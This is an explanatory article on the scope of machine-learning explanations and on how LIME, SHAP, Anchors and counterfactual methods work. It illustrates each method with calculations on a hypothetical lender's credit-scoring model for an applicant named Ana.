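# Global, local and cohort-level explanations of machine-learning models

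## What global, local and cohort-level explanations are

An explanation of a machine-learning model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model arrives at its predictions. Explanations differ in scope, which is the set of cases for which an explanation has to hold. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all the cases on which people use it. A local explanation deals with one prediction, and a cohort explanation with a defined group of cases, such as a hospital's older patients or a bank's newest customers.

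*Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (Watson, 2021) describes the standard setup, in which an algorithm takes past cases with known outcomes and infers a function that predicts the outcome of a new case from its inputs. This function is the model, and each input is a feature. A feature might be an applicant's income in a lender's model or the activity of a gene in a hospital's model.

Some fitted functions are short enough to read, such as a linear formula with a handful of weights or a brief list of rules. Others pass the inputs through thousands or millions of parameters, so even their developers can't trace how they produce a given prediction. People call such a model a black box, and they use the same term for a model its owner keeps secret, because in both cases the user must rely on the inputs and outputs alone.

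A developer who wants explanations can build a readable model, or can train whatever model predicts best and explain it afterwards with a separate method (post-hoc explanation). Watson reports that researchers disagree about which to prefer when the stakes are high. Some would allow only readable models, while Watson and others have argued that doctors should use whatever technology gives the best outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. Some post-hoc methods are model-specific, meaning that they use the inner structure of a particular kind of model. Watson judges these generally more efficient and reliable when that structure is known. Model-agnostic methods only require submitting cases to a model and reading its predictions, so they also work on secret models. They include LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple formula around one case, and many methods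 for finding counterfactual explanations, which state a small change to a case that would have changed the prediction.

### A loan model with known workings

Explanations of a real black-box model are hard to check because the user does not know how the model works. An invented model avoids this problem because its workings are known. Suppose a lender scores its customers on three features: length of credit history, income and number of missed payments.

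- Customers with under 2 years of history score their income in thousands of dollars, plus 10.
- Customers with 2 years or more score 80, minus 15 for each missed payment.

The lender approves anyone who scores 60 or more. Its customers are split evenly between the two groups. Ana has 18 months of history, an income of $42,000 and 1 missed payment. She scores 42 + 10 = 52, so the lender refuses her.

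Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study a model built the same way, in which one feature decides which of two linear formulas applies. They point out that a large class of neural networks does this on a larger scale, dividing the input space into many regions with a separate linear formula in each.

Now suppose that neither Ana nor the lender's staff can read the formulas. A global explanation would give the lender a statement about its customers as a whole, perhaps a ranking of the three features by their weight in the scores. A cohort explanation would give it one statement about customers with short histories and another about the rest. A local explanation would give Ana a number for each of her three features, or a change in her circumstances that would have led to approval.

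### The formal definitions

Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, define the scopes exactly. Their own application is a neural network that predicts which of two recipes a person will prefer, but the definitions suit any model. Let *f* be the black box, *X* the set of possible inputs, and *A* a region of *X*, i.e. some set of cases. An explanation is a simpler model *T* from a class of candidates that the analyst chooses, such as lists of rules. The quantity *L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) measures how badly *T* imitates *f* on the region *A*, and *Ω*(*T*) measures how complicated *T* is, for instance by counting its rules. Then *T* is an explanation of *f* on *A* if

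*L*(*T*, *f*, *A*) ≤ inf *L*(*T′*, *f*, *A*) + *ε*  and  *Ω*(*T*) ≤ *κ*,

where the infimum (the lowest achievable error) runs over all candidates *T′*. In words, *T* has to imitate the black box on that region almost as well as any candidate can, within a tolerance *ε*, and it has to stay below a complexity limit *κ*.

The scope then depends only on the choice of *A*. For a global explanation, *A* is the task-relevant region, for example all the inputs on which people intend to use the model. For a local explanation at a case *x\**, *A* is a ball containing every input within a distance *r* of *x\**. Fossemò and colleagues' general definition holds for any non-empty region, so it also covers cohort explanations, which they do not define separately. For a cohort explanation, *A* is a group, such as all customers with under 2 years of history.

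An explanation can meet the first condition in these definitions by being the best of the candidates, even if it imitates the model poorly. This may happen if every candidate is a single straight-line formula and the region contains both of the lender's groups. Fidelity, the closeness of an explanation to what the model does within the scope, must therefore be measured separately. The definition of a local explanation also doesn't specify how large *r* should be or how to measure distance. Ana is six months short of the two-year line, so a large ball around her includes customers whom the lender scores by the other formula, and an explanation of that ball is only partly about the formula the lender used to refuse her.

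### Who asks which question

*On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024) matches local and global explanations to the people who need them. Customers and patients' physicians need local explanations because they deal with decisions about one person. Business managers and scientists mostly want global ones because they look for broad patterns. Developers want local explanations to debug odd cases and global ones to improve the model's components. The paper recognises only these two scopes, but one of its examples is a regulator who wants to know whether a model performs equally well on two subpopulations, which is a question about cohorts. For the loan model, the questions are roughly as follows.

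| | Global | Cohort | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned a sensible pattern overall? | For which customers does the pattern change? | Why did the model misjudge this unusual applicant? |
| Auditor | Which features drive the lender's decisions? | Does the model treat short-history customers differently? | Does the reason given for this refusal match the model? |
| Ana | What does the lender look at in general? | How does it treat people in my position? | Why did it refuse me, and what would have changed that? |

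### Whether cohort explanations are a class of their own

Many surveys have no category for cohort-level explanations. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), for example, sorts methods into local ones, which give a rationale for an individual case, and global ones, which describe the model across a dataset or patient population. Watson treats local and global explanations as the ends of a spectrum, with explanations of subpopulations somewhere in between.

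The cohort-finding method in *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) can span the spectrum from global to local explanations through a setting for the expected number of groups. With one group it can produce a global explanation, and with as many groups as cases the result amounts to a set of local ones. As the number of groups increases, the explanation becomes longer and more faithful to each case.

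A hypothetical diagnosis model illustrates why cohort-level explanations are useful. It uses two features, a patient's age and the share of relatives with the disease. A feature counts as important for a patient if a small change in it would flip the prediction. Across all patients, age matters more than family history. But both features matter in young patients with a strong family history, only age matters in young or middle-aged patients with little family history, and neither matters in older patients. These differences don't show up in the overall figure and are hard to see in a long list of individual figures.

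In *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of his textbook, Molnar uses only global and local methods to explain groups. He writes that one can treat a group as if it were the complete dataset and run a global method on it, or explain each member separately and then list or pool the results. Stiglic, Kocbek and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare*, report both positions, but their own two classes overlap. They list MUSE under both global and local. This method produces if-then rules for a whole model and further rules for a part of the data that an expert selects. Søgaard (2021), in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks*, classes group methods as local, because he counts a method as global only if it fits something to a sample, which normally has to be representative.

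Meng and colleagues make a good argument against the part of Molnar's proposal that pools local explanations. If two models behave identically inside a group and differently outside it, an explanation of the group should be the same for both. Pooled local explanations may well differ, though, because methods such as LIME and SHAP (which divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory) can draw on cases outside the group when they explain a member, and averaging does not remove the influence of those cases.

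The other half of Molnar's proposal, treating the group as the complete dataset, holds up fairly well. *CohEx* does something similar to fix the problem, recomputing each member's explanation from the group's data alone. But Molnar's account lacks a way to find the group. Meng and colleagues note that the choice of members and the explanation depend on each other, because a good cohort is one whose members share an explanation, and the explanation changes when the membership does. Discovering the groups is therefore a further task that neither a global nor a local method performs by itself. If an auditor names the group beforehand, though, "cohort explanation" is mainly a convenient label for applying a familiar method to a smaller dataset.

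Authors also disagree on what counts as a group. Meng and colleagues accept any subset of the data or region of the inputs. *ReasonX* (2026) describes research on sub-populations of similar cases that also receive the same prediction and share similar explanations. All the lender's short-history customers would be a cohort in the first sense, but the second would require separating those who were refused from those who were approved.

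### Two meanings of "global"

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, object that researchers use "global" (or "model-level") for two different kinds of explanation. One explains the model itself, as the product of the process that made it, by describing what its parts do and how it would differ if it had been built differently. The other summarizes the model's decisions on a large collection of cases.

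In the loan model, the two formulas and the pass mark describe the mechanism. The share of the variation in scores that income accounts for is a summary of the model's decisions, and it depends on who the customers are. If the lender stopped accepting newcomers, so that nearly every customer had a long history, income would account for almost none of the variation, even though the formulas had not changed. Model-agnostic methods, which work from inputs and outputs, mostly produce summaries. Molnar doubts that people can take in a whole mechanism if it has more than a handful of parameters. He thinks they usually look at parts of it, such as single weights.

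Jacovi and colleagues also criticize the term "local," because people use explanations to form expectations about new cases. Someone who learns why the model refused Ana will tend to apply the reason to the next applicant, even though a local explanation is meant to cover only her case.

### Scope is separate from form

An explanation's scope and form vary independently, although in practice feature rankings are often global and counterfactuals are often local. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) lists scope and format (feature weights, natural language, examples) in separate columns.

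Feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution, exist at every level. A lender can ask how much income matters across all customers or how much it mattered in Ana's case. Amoukou and Brunel combine levels by dividing the cases into regions where the same features matter, computing a global importance inside each region, and assigning the result to every case in that region as a local attribution.

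*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the clearest treatment of rules and counterfactuals. It defines a sufficient reason as a set of features that, when held at their current values, guarantee the same prediction whatever values the other features take. A contrastive reason is a set of features that can be changed to give a different prediction while the rest stay fixed. It corresponds to a counterfactual when one measures the size of a change by the number of features altered. Both definitions are local because they start from one case. The global versions require the same set of features to work for every possible case, although the new values in a contrastive reason may differ from case to case.

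Ana's credit history and income together are a local sufficient reason for her refusal, because with 18 months and $42,000 she scores 52 however many payments she has missed. For the whole model, only the full set of three features is sufficient, because each can change the decision for somebody. Bassan and colleagues say that strict global reasons often include nearly every feature and so explain little. The usual fix is to require only that the prediction stay the same with at least a chosen probability. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a local example, in which an applicant's income is a relevant explanation because the model will likely treat anyone with that income alike, whatever their age. In the global version, Bassan and colleagues average this probability over all cases, which makes it a summary of decisions in the sense of Jacovi and colleagues.

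Counterfactuals also exist for groups. *ReasonX* cites methods that cluster the counterfactuals of many individuals, and others that learn rules of recourse for a whole group, which describe changes people could make to get a better decision. Calderon and Reichart list counterfactuals as both local and global, since an analyst can alter one concept in many texts and average the effect on the predictions.

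Much of the confusion over how to classify explanation methods comes from sorting them by how their output might be used. Søgaard compared ten taxonomies and found that, of the six methods classified in more than one, four received conflicting labels. Most of the taxonomies classify LIME as local, but one classifies it as both local and global, presumably because an analyst can run it on many cases and pool the results. Søgaard replies that an analyst can do this with every local method, and that it does not make any of them global.

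## How LIME explains a single prediction

The formal definition of a local explanation does not specify how large a region around the case the explanation must cover, and LIME sets no sharp boundary. LIME makes altered copies of the case, records the model's prediction for each copy, and fits a simple formula to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies that most resemble the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced the method in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). According to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), 21,343 papers had cited it by January 2025.

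### The 2016 algorithm

Many models work on inputs that people can't read. A text classifier, for example, may turn each word into a long list of numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore describe the case a second time, as a string of ones and zeros that a person can interpret. For a text, each position stands for a word, with 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. For an image, each position stands for a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, with 1 for the original patch and 0 for a greyed-out one. For a row in a table, a position can stand for a range of values, such as an income between $33,000 and $47,000. The case, *x*, becomes a string *x′* of all ones.

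LIME then produces copies by switching some of the ones to zeros. It randomly picks how many ones to keep, and then which ones, so some copies of a long text lack a single word and others lack nearly all of them. The model can't process these strings, so LIME converts each string *z′* back into an ordinary input *z* and records the model's prediction *f*(*z*). For a classifier, *f*(*z*) is normally the probability of one class, and each class gets its own explanation.

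The explanation is the formula *g*, from a family *G* of readable formulas, that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + *Ω*(*g*), where

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) = Σ *π*(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²  and  *π*(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²).

The sum runs over all the copies. For each copy, LIME squares the gap between the model's prediction and the formula's, then multiplies the result by the weight *π*(*z*). The weight depends on the distance *D* between the copy and the original. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest using cosine distance, which compares the mix of words, for texts and ordinary straight-line distance for images. The bandwidth *σ* controls how fast the weight falls as *D* grows. A copy identical to the original has weight 1, a copy at distance *σ* has weight 0.37, and one at twice that distance has weight 0.02.

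*Ω*(*g*) measures complexity, as in the definitions of Fossemò and colleagues. *G* could contain decision trees, with *Ω* as their depth, but the 2016 paper uses linear formulas, which give each position in the string a weight and add up the results. It sets a hard limit on the length of the explanation by making *Ω* zero if at most *K* of these weights are nonzero, and infinite otherwise.

The limit makes the exact problem very slow to solve. A text with 200 different words has more than 20 quadrillion possible sets of ten, and an exact search would have to compare the best formula for each set. LIME instead approximates the solution in two steps. It first runs the Lasso, a form of regression that adds a penalty for the total absolute size of the weights. Under a heavy penalty, all the weights are zero. As LIME reduces the penalty, features enter the formula a few at a time, and LIME stops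 when it has *K* of them. Because the penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected features, LIME then discards those weights and fits the *K* features again by least squares, without the penalty.

The time LIME takes to explain a prediction depends on the speed of the model and the number of copies, not on the size of the dataset. In 2016, explaining a prediction by a random forest with 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies, took under 3 seconds on a laptop. Explaining one by Inception, Google's image classifier, took around ten minutes.

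One of the paper's examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the test posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The test accuracy did not reveal that the classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless elsewhere.

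The 2016 paper also proposes SP-LIME, a procedure for choosing a small and varied set of explanations to represent the whole model.

### The default version for tables

A lender's data consists mostly of numbers, and it's not obvious what removing a number from a row would mean. The public software handles this in its own way, which differs from the 2016 description at almost every step. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, set out the default procedure for numerical features:

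1. LIME cuts each feature into four ranges, or bins, at the quartiles of a reference dataset, so that each bin holds a quarter of the data.
2. For every copy, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature. It then draws a value inside that bin from a bell curve with the bin's own mean and spread, cut off at the edges.
3. It gives the copy a 1 for each feature whose bin matches that of the original case, and a 0 for each feature whose bin differs.
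4. It weights the copy by exp(−*k*/2*ν*²), where *k* is the number of features whose bins differ and *ν* is the bandwidth.
5. It fits a linear formula to the ones and zeros.

According to its documentation, the LIME package makes 5,000 copies by default and uses ridge regression, i.e. least squares with a mild penalty on large weights. It uses the Lasso only if the analyst asks for it. If the explanation is limited to six features or fewer, the program adds them one by one. If the limit is higher, it fits all the features and keeps those with the largest weights.

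This version measures distance rather crudely. Suppose Ana's income of $42,000 lies in a bin from $33,000 to $47,000. A copy with an income of $34,000 counts as unchanged, and a copy with $48,000 counts as changed, although $48,000 is closer to Ana's income. Two customers who fall in the same bin for every feature get the same explanation, apart from random noise. LIME also draws each feature separately, so the copies don't preserve any correlation between features in the data.

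The default neighbourhood is also very wide. The documentation sets the bandwidth at 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, and a public copy of the source code, *lime tabular*, has the same formula. (Garreau and von Luxburg put the 0.75 under the square root, which makes the bandwidth slightly larger.) With the documented bandwidth, a copy of the case with every feature in a different bin still has a weight of 0.41, however many features there are. The copies come from all over the dataset, and the weights do little to focus the explanation on those near the case.

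In this version, a coefficient compares one bin with the other three. Suppose the copies from the four income bins average $25,000, $40,000, $55,000 and $80,000, and Ana is in the second. Copies in her bin have on average $13,300 less than copies in the other bins. Among customers with short histories, that difference lowers the score by 13.3 points. But with three features and the default bandwidth, only 54% of the weight falls on copies with short histories, and income has no effect on the rest. LIME would therefore report "income between $33,000 and $47,000: −7.2". The minus sign means that copies in her bin score lower on average than copies in the other bins, not that more income would lower her score.

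### Ana's refusal, on the raw features

The package can skip the bins and draw the copies from a bell curve centred on the case, which makes LIME easier to check by hand. Dieber and Kirrane (2020) note in *Why model why?* that LIME treats every model as a black box, even a readable one, so it makes no use of the lender's two formulas.

Suppose the copies' incomes vary around Ana's $42,000 and their numbers of missed payments vary around her 1. A third feature is 1 for established customers, meaning those with 2 or more years of history, and 0 for the rest. The three features vary independently, and *p* is the share of the total weight that falls on established customers.

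An extra $1,000 of income adds 1 point to the score for copies with short histories and nothing for established ones. The surrogate has only one income coefficient for both groups, and because the features vary independently, least squares sets it to the weighted average, (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*. Likewise, a missed payment doesn't change the score in the short-history group but lowers it by 15 points in the established group, so its coefficient is −15*p*. The coefficient for being established is the difference between the two groups' scores at Ana's own income and payment record. The established formula gives 80 − 15 = 65 and the short-history formula gives 52, so the coefficient is +13.

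At *p* = 0.2 the surrogate's coefficients are therefore 0.8 points per $1,000 of income and −3 points per missed payment. The true effects for Ana are 1 and 0. At *p* = 0.5 the coefficients, which are meant to be local, are 0.5 and −7.5. Only the +13 is correct at both values of *p*.

The bandwidth determines *p*. Each established copy differs from Ana by 1 on the history feature, which multiplies its weight by exp(−1/*σ*²). The table shows the result for plain least squares and a large number of copies, half of them established, as half of the lender's customers are. The bandwidth of 1.84 is the package's default for three features, converted to the 2016 formula.

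| Bandwidth *σ* | Share *p* of weight on established customers | Points per $1,000 of income | Points per missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.3 |
| 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −3.0 |
| 1.84 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −6.4 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.50 | −7.5 |
| *True effects for Ana* | | *1* | *0* |

A LIME coefficient is thus an average effect over a weighted sample of imaginary customers. It equals the effect for Ana only if the model behaves the same way across that sample. Ana is 8 points short of approval. From the coefficients at *p* = 0.5, she would conclude that she needs another $16,000 of income, or that clearing her missed payment would bring her within half a point of approval. In fact, $8,000 is enough, and clearing the missed payment would not help her while her history is under two years.

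Comparing the surrogate with Ana's own score would not reveal the error, because only the slopes are wrong. At her values, the surrogate gives exactly 52 at every bandwidth. A measure of fit over all the copies is better at revealing the error, but it can still look acceptable. Suppose the weighted copies have a standard deviation of $10,000 in income and two-thirds of a missed payment. Then the surrogate reproduces 75% of the variation in the model's scores at *p* = 0.2 and 65% at *p* = 0.5. Many analysts would accept 75%, even though that surrogate attributes 3 points to something that has no effect on Ana's score.

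### Choosing the bandwidth

The narrowest bandwidth in the table seems best, but too narrow a bandwidth can hide the effect of an established history. At *σ* = 0.3, the half of the 5,000 copies with an established history would together weigh less than a twentieth of a single copy. The regression would have almost no information about that effect, and the ridge penalty would shrink its coefficient from 13 nearly to zero. Ana's explanation would give the right figure for income but would no longer show that six more months would put her over the threshold.

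Garreau and von Luxburg observed something similar on real data. They trained a model on a dataset of wines and ran LIME's default table version 100 times at each of many bandwidths, with 1,000 copies per run. The coefficients were close to zero at the narrowest bandwidths and levelled off at the widest. One coefficient changed sign in between, so the choice of bandwidth determined whether an analyst would have reported that the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

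They advise using a large bandwidth and consider the default satisfactory. A large bandwidth does keep the coefficients away from the range where they vanish or flip. But as Ana's case shows, a stable coefficient may be an average over customers to whom the model applies a different formula. A wide bandwidth makes the explanation less local, so an analyst who wants to know about Ana in particular can't treat the default as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues tuned LIME's settings by cross-validation in their 2016 experiments. A sensible minimum is to recompute an explanation at several bandwidths and check whether the coefficients stay stable.

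### Strengths and admitted limits

LIME's main attraction is that it is model-agnostic. The same code can explain a random forest and a neural network, so a developer can compare explanations of rival models before choosing one, and it will also work on future kinds of model. The analyst can keep the output short by setting its length. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can also use the copies to estimate how faithfully the formula imitates the model, and show the estimate to the user. The package returns this estimate as R², the share of variation used above for Ana.

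The 2016 paper describes two limits of LIME. One is that the representation may be unable to express the model's reason. For example, if a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of present and missing patches can explain the label, because the tone is spread over the whole picture. The same would happen with the lender's model if the analyst left credit history out of the explanation. LIME would have no feature to show that the model uses two scoring formulas, so it could only blend them.

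The other limit is strong non-linearity close to the case. A linear formula gives each feature a single weight, so if the model bends sharply nearby, there may be no faithful linear formula. Ana's credit history is six months from such a bend. Even with credit history among the features, a linear surrogate can't express that income counts only for customers with short histories, because it can only add up separate contributions. A small decision tree could, and LIME's general definition allows one, but the package fits a linear formula.

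Knab and colleagues sort the problems that later researchers have raised into five groups: copies that don't represent the neighbourhood, poor fidelity, output that users find hard to interpret, instability between runs, and slow computation. They note that these problems interact, since using more copies, for example, can make the result more stable but slower to compute.

### SHAP as a regression with other weights

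The analyst chooses LIME's distance measure, bandwidth and complexity limit by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with choices derived from a few requirements. Their method, SHAP, also describes a case by a string of ones and zeros and fits a linear formula, but a 1 means that the feature's value is known and a 0 means that it is unknown.

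Let *v*(*S*) be the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set *S* are known. The SHAP value of feature *i*, among *M* features in total, is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that leave *i* out, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. This is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide the gains of a joint project among its members. Imagine revealing the features one at a time and noting how much the expected prediction moves at each step. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders.

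For Ana, suppose the lender's customers have an average income of $50,000 and an average of 0.6 missed payments, and that the three features are independent. The average score is then 60 for short-history customers and 71 for established ones, which gives an overall average of 65.5. If Ana's credit history is still unknown, revealing her missed payment lowers the expected score by 3 points, because she might be an established customer. If her short history is already known, revealing the missed payment doesn't change the score. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so the missed payment's SHAP value is the average of the two effects, −1.5. The same calculation gives −6 each for her history and income. The three values add up to −13.5, the difference between Ana's score of 52 and the average of 65.5.

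One of the requirements is this exact sum, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. Another is consistency, which means that a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, or the same, regardless of the other features. The third is that features missing from the original case get an attribution of zero. Among additive formulas of this kind, only the Shapley values satisfy all three.

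The link with LIME is that weighted least squares can produce these values too. The error term stays the same, the complexity limit disappears, and a string with *s* known features gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ (*M* choose *s*) · *s* · (*M* − *s*) ].

With four features, strings with one or three known features have weight 1/4, and strings with two have weight 1/8. These weights fall and then rise again as a copy loses features, whereas LIME's fall steadily. The strings with all features known and with none known have infinite weight, so the formula must exactly match the model's prediction for the case and the average prediction, respectively. Lundberg and Lee named this version Kernel SHAP.

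SHAP has no bandwidth, but the analyst still has to decide what "unknown" means. In practice the program usually fills the gaps with values from a set of background cases, so the choice of background partly determines how local the explanation is, as the bandwidth does in LIME. Ana's −1.5 for a payment that has no effect on her score comes from the established customers in the background. If the lender compared her only with customers who have short histories, the average would be 60, and SHAP would attribute all 8 points of the difference to her income. Both sets of figures are correct Shapley values for different comparisons, but the comparison with the smaller group describes how the lender scored her.

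### Anchors and the reach of an explanation

A LIME explanation doesn't show which other cases it applies to. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who developed LIME, raised this objection themselves in *Anchors* (2018). They trained a neural network to judge whether a sentence was positive or negative. For a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight, which was accurate for that sentence. A reader who assumed that "not" would also have a positive effect in a sentence containing "not good" would have predicted the network's behaviour wrongly. They also criticise LIME's output for not indicating how faithful it is. This is slightly unfair, because the software computes a measure of fit, but a user who gets only a list of weights won't see it.

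Their alternative is a rule, which they call an anchor. Take a rule *R* that is true of the case *x*, such as "the words 'not' and 'bad' both occur". It is an anchor if, among altered copies *z* that also satisfy the rule, the model gives the same prediction as for *x* with at least a chosen probability *τ*:

P( *f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*) | *z* satisfies *R* ) ≥ *τ*.

The paper sets *τ* at 0.95. The probability on the left is the rule's precision. The rule's coverage is the share of all altered copies it applies to, and among rules that are precise enough, the method selects for high coverage. An anchor is similar to Bassan and colleagues' sufficient reason, but it is probabilistic and its conditions may be ranges instead of exact values.

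The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of conditions, so the program builds a rule one condition at a time. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and tries adding each available condition. To estimate the precision of each candidate rule, it draws altered copies that satisfy the rule and checks the model's predictions on them. It concentrates its sampling on the candidates that could still be the best, which reduces the number of calls to the model. It adds the condition that gives the highest precision and repeats until the estimate shows with sufficient confidence that the precision has reached *τ*. Stopping early also helps coverage, because short rules tend to apply to more cases.

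For tables, the program keeps the conditions of the rule fixed and samples the other values in the row together from real data. This preserves more of the correlations between features than default LIME does. In a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor for a bad loan was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For a good loan with a middling credit score, the rule needed a second condition on the loan amount.

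With the income bins used earlier, Ana's anchor would be "under 2 years of history and an income between $33,000 and $47,000". Every customer who fits this description scores less than 60, so the rule's precision is 100%. It covers one customer in eight. Neither condition is enough alone, because some newcomers earn well and some established customers in her income range have clean records. The rule rightly omits missed payments, which LIME and SHAP both counted against her. Another applicant can easily tell whether the rule applies to him.

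The guarantee depends on the altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues admit that their copies of images, in which another picture covers everything outside the anchor, are quite unrealistic. They also expect longer rules for cases close to the model's decision boundary, and a long rule covers few other cases. An anchor also contains no amounts. An applicant with a short history and $34,000 would get the same rule as Ana, although he is 16 points short of approval and she is 8 points short.

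## How counterfactual explanations are computed for one person and for a group

A counterfactual explanation shows how much an input would have to change to produce a different outcome, which an anchor does not. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a person who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000. They proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, as part of an argument about European data-protection law, and valued them because they don't require describing the model's internal workings.

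A counterfactual explanation describes how a model's score depended on certain features: the model returned one score because those features had certain values, and it would have returned another if they had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Many such explanations can be true of a single decision. Wachter and colleagues consider the ideal one to be the one that changes the values as little as possible, so finding it requires a search and a way to measure the size of a change.

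### The 2017 formulation

To train a model, a developer holds the past cases fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the predictions match the known outcomes. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed instead, and adjust the case until the prediction matches the one they want. The altered case *x′* is the solution of

min over *x′*, max over *λ*:  *λ* · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

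Here *x* is the original case, *f*(*x′*) is the model's prediction for the altered case, and *y′* is the wanted prediction. The first term grows as the prediction gets further from *y′*, and the second is the distance between the two cases. *λ* sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. The program finds the best *x′* for a given *λ*, then raises *λ* and solves again until the prediction is close enough to *y′*.

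Suppose that Ana can change only her income, and that a rise of $10,000 counts as a distance of 1. She is 8 points short, so for a rise of *δ* thousand dollars the program minimises *λ*(*δ* − 8)² + *δ*/10. At *λ* = 0.01 the best rise is $3,000, which leaves her 5 points short. At *λ* = 0.1 it is $7,500, and at *λ* = 1 it is $7,950, which would bring her score to 59.95. The lender would still refuse her, so in practice someone has to round the answer up or aim slightly above the pass mark.

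The squared term also penalises a prediction that overshoots the target. If the target is 60, a score of 65 is penalised even though the lender would be just as willing to approve it. For a yes-or-no decision, it makes more sense to require approval and then minimise only the distance. *ReasonX*, which searches for counterfactuals in decision trees, does this.

Wachter and colleagues searched with ADAM, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. It follows the slope of the objective downhill and can get stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. They therefore ran it from several random starting points, kept the best result, and suggested offering the other low points as alternative explanations. The lender's model gives ADAM no slope to follow for length of history, because the score jumps when a customer reaches two years but a few more days make no difference on either side of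 that threshold. A search that started at Ana's own values would find the income change and miss the change in length of history.

The remaining choice is the distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest, as a sensible first choice,

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*,

where the sum runs over the features *k* and MAD*ₖ* is the median absolute deviation of feature *k*. To get it, one finds the feature's median in a reference dataset, measures how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. Dividing by it puts dollars and months on a common scale. It also makes a change cheap if people differ widely on that feature. The MAD is less sensitive than the standard deviation to a few extreme values, such as one millionaire among the customers.

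### Two true counterfactuals for Ana

If Ana earned $8,000 more, she would score 60. If she had six more months of history, the lender would use its other formula and she would score 80 − 15 = 65. Either change alone is enough.

If the MAD in a credit bureau's data is $10,000 for income and 24 months for length of history, the income change has a distance of 8/10 = 0.8 and the wait has a distance of 6/24 = 0.25, so the nearest counterfactual is to wait. The lender might instead measure the spread among its own new customers. If their histories are evenly distributed between 0 and 24 months, the MAD is only 6 months, and the same wait has a distance of 1. If the MAD for income is still $10,000, the income change is now the nearest counterfactual.

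| Change | Score | Distance if the history MAD is 24 months | Distance if it is 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 more income | 60 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Six more months of history | 65 | **0.25** | 1.0 |

Ana and the model are the same in both columns, and both counterfactuals are true in each. The choice of reference data determines which one she is given. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) concludes more generally that there is no single definition of a counterfactual. It lists properties that one might require, and finds that some combinations are incompatible and that each compatible set yields a different kind of counterfactual.

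Wachter and colleagues showed how the choice of distance affects explanations of a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and score on the admission test, the LSAT. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. When they measured distance by the squared differences in the raw values, some answers included grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Grade averages have a much smaller numerical range than test scores, so a change of several grade points added little to the distance. Once they adjusted for each feature's spread, no grade average changed by more than 0.2. With the MAD distance, the explanations changed only the test score and, for the two students recorded as black, their race.

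A counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the prediction depended on race. But as Wachter and colleagues warn, the absence of a feature from a counterfactual doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant. If the lender tells Ana only about the income change, she has no reason to suspect that her short history matters too.

It can also be unclear how many cases a counterfactual covers. Bassan and colleagues' contrastive reason is a set of features that one can change to alter the prediction, but it guarantees only that some new values will work. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines a stricter kind, which fixes some features, restricts others to given values, and guarantees a different prediction for every case that meets those conditions. For Ana, the contrastive reason is "income". The stricter explanation would be "any income of $50,000 or more, while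 your history is under two years", which tells her what income to aim for.

### Requirements added since 2017

*Fair Recourse for All* (2026) gives the terms researchers now use. A counterfactual is valid if it changes the prediction, and its proximity is how close it is to the original case. The other common requirements each address a particular way that a valid, nearby counterfactual can still be useless.

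A counterfactual may change too many features at once. Wachter and colleagues preferred a sum of absolute differences to a sum of squares for this reason. Suppose two features are on the same scale and each adds one point to the score per unit. To gain 8 points, one can change a single feature by 8 or both by 4. The squares add up to 64 for the single change and 32 for the pair, so minimising squared distance spreads the change out. The absolute differences add up to 8 either way, but if one feature is even slightly more effective, changing only that feature gives the smallest sum. Other methods count the changed features directly.

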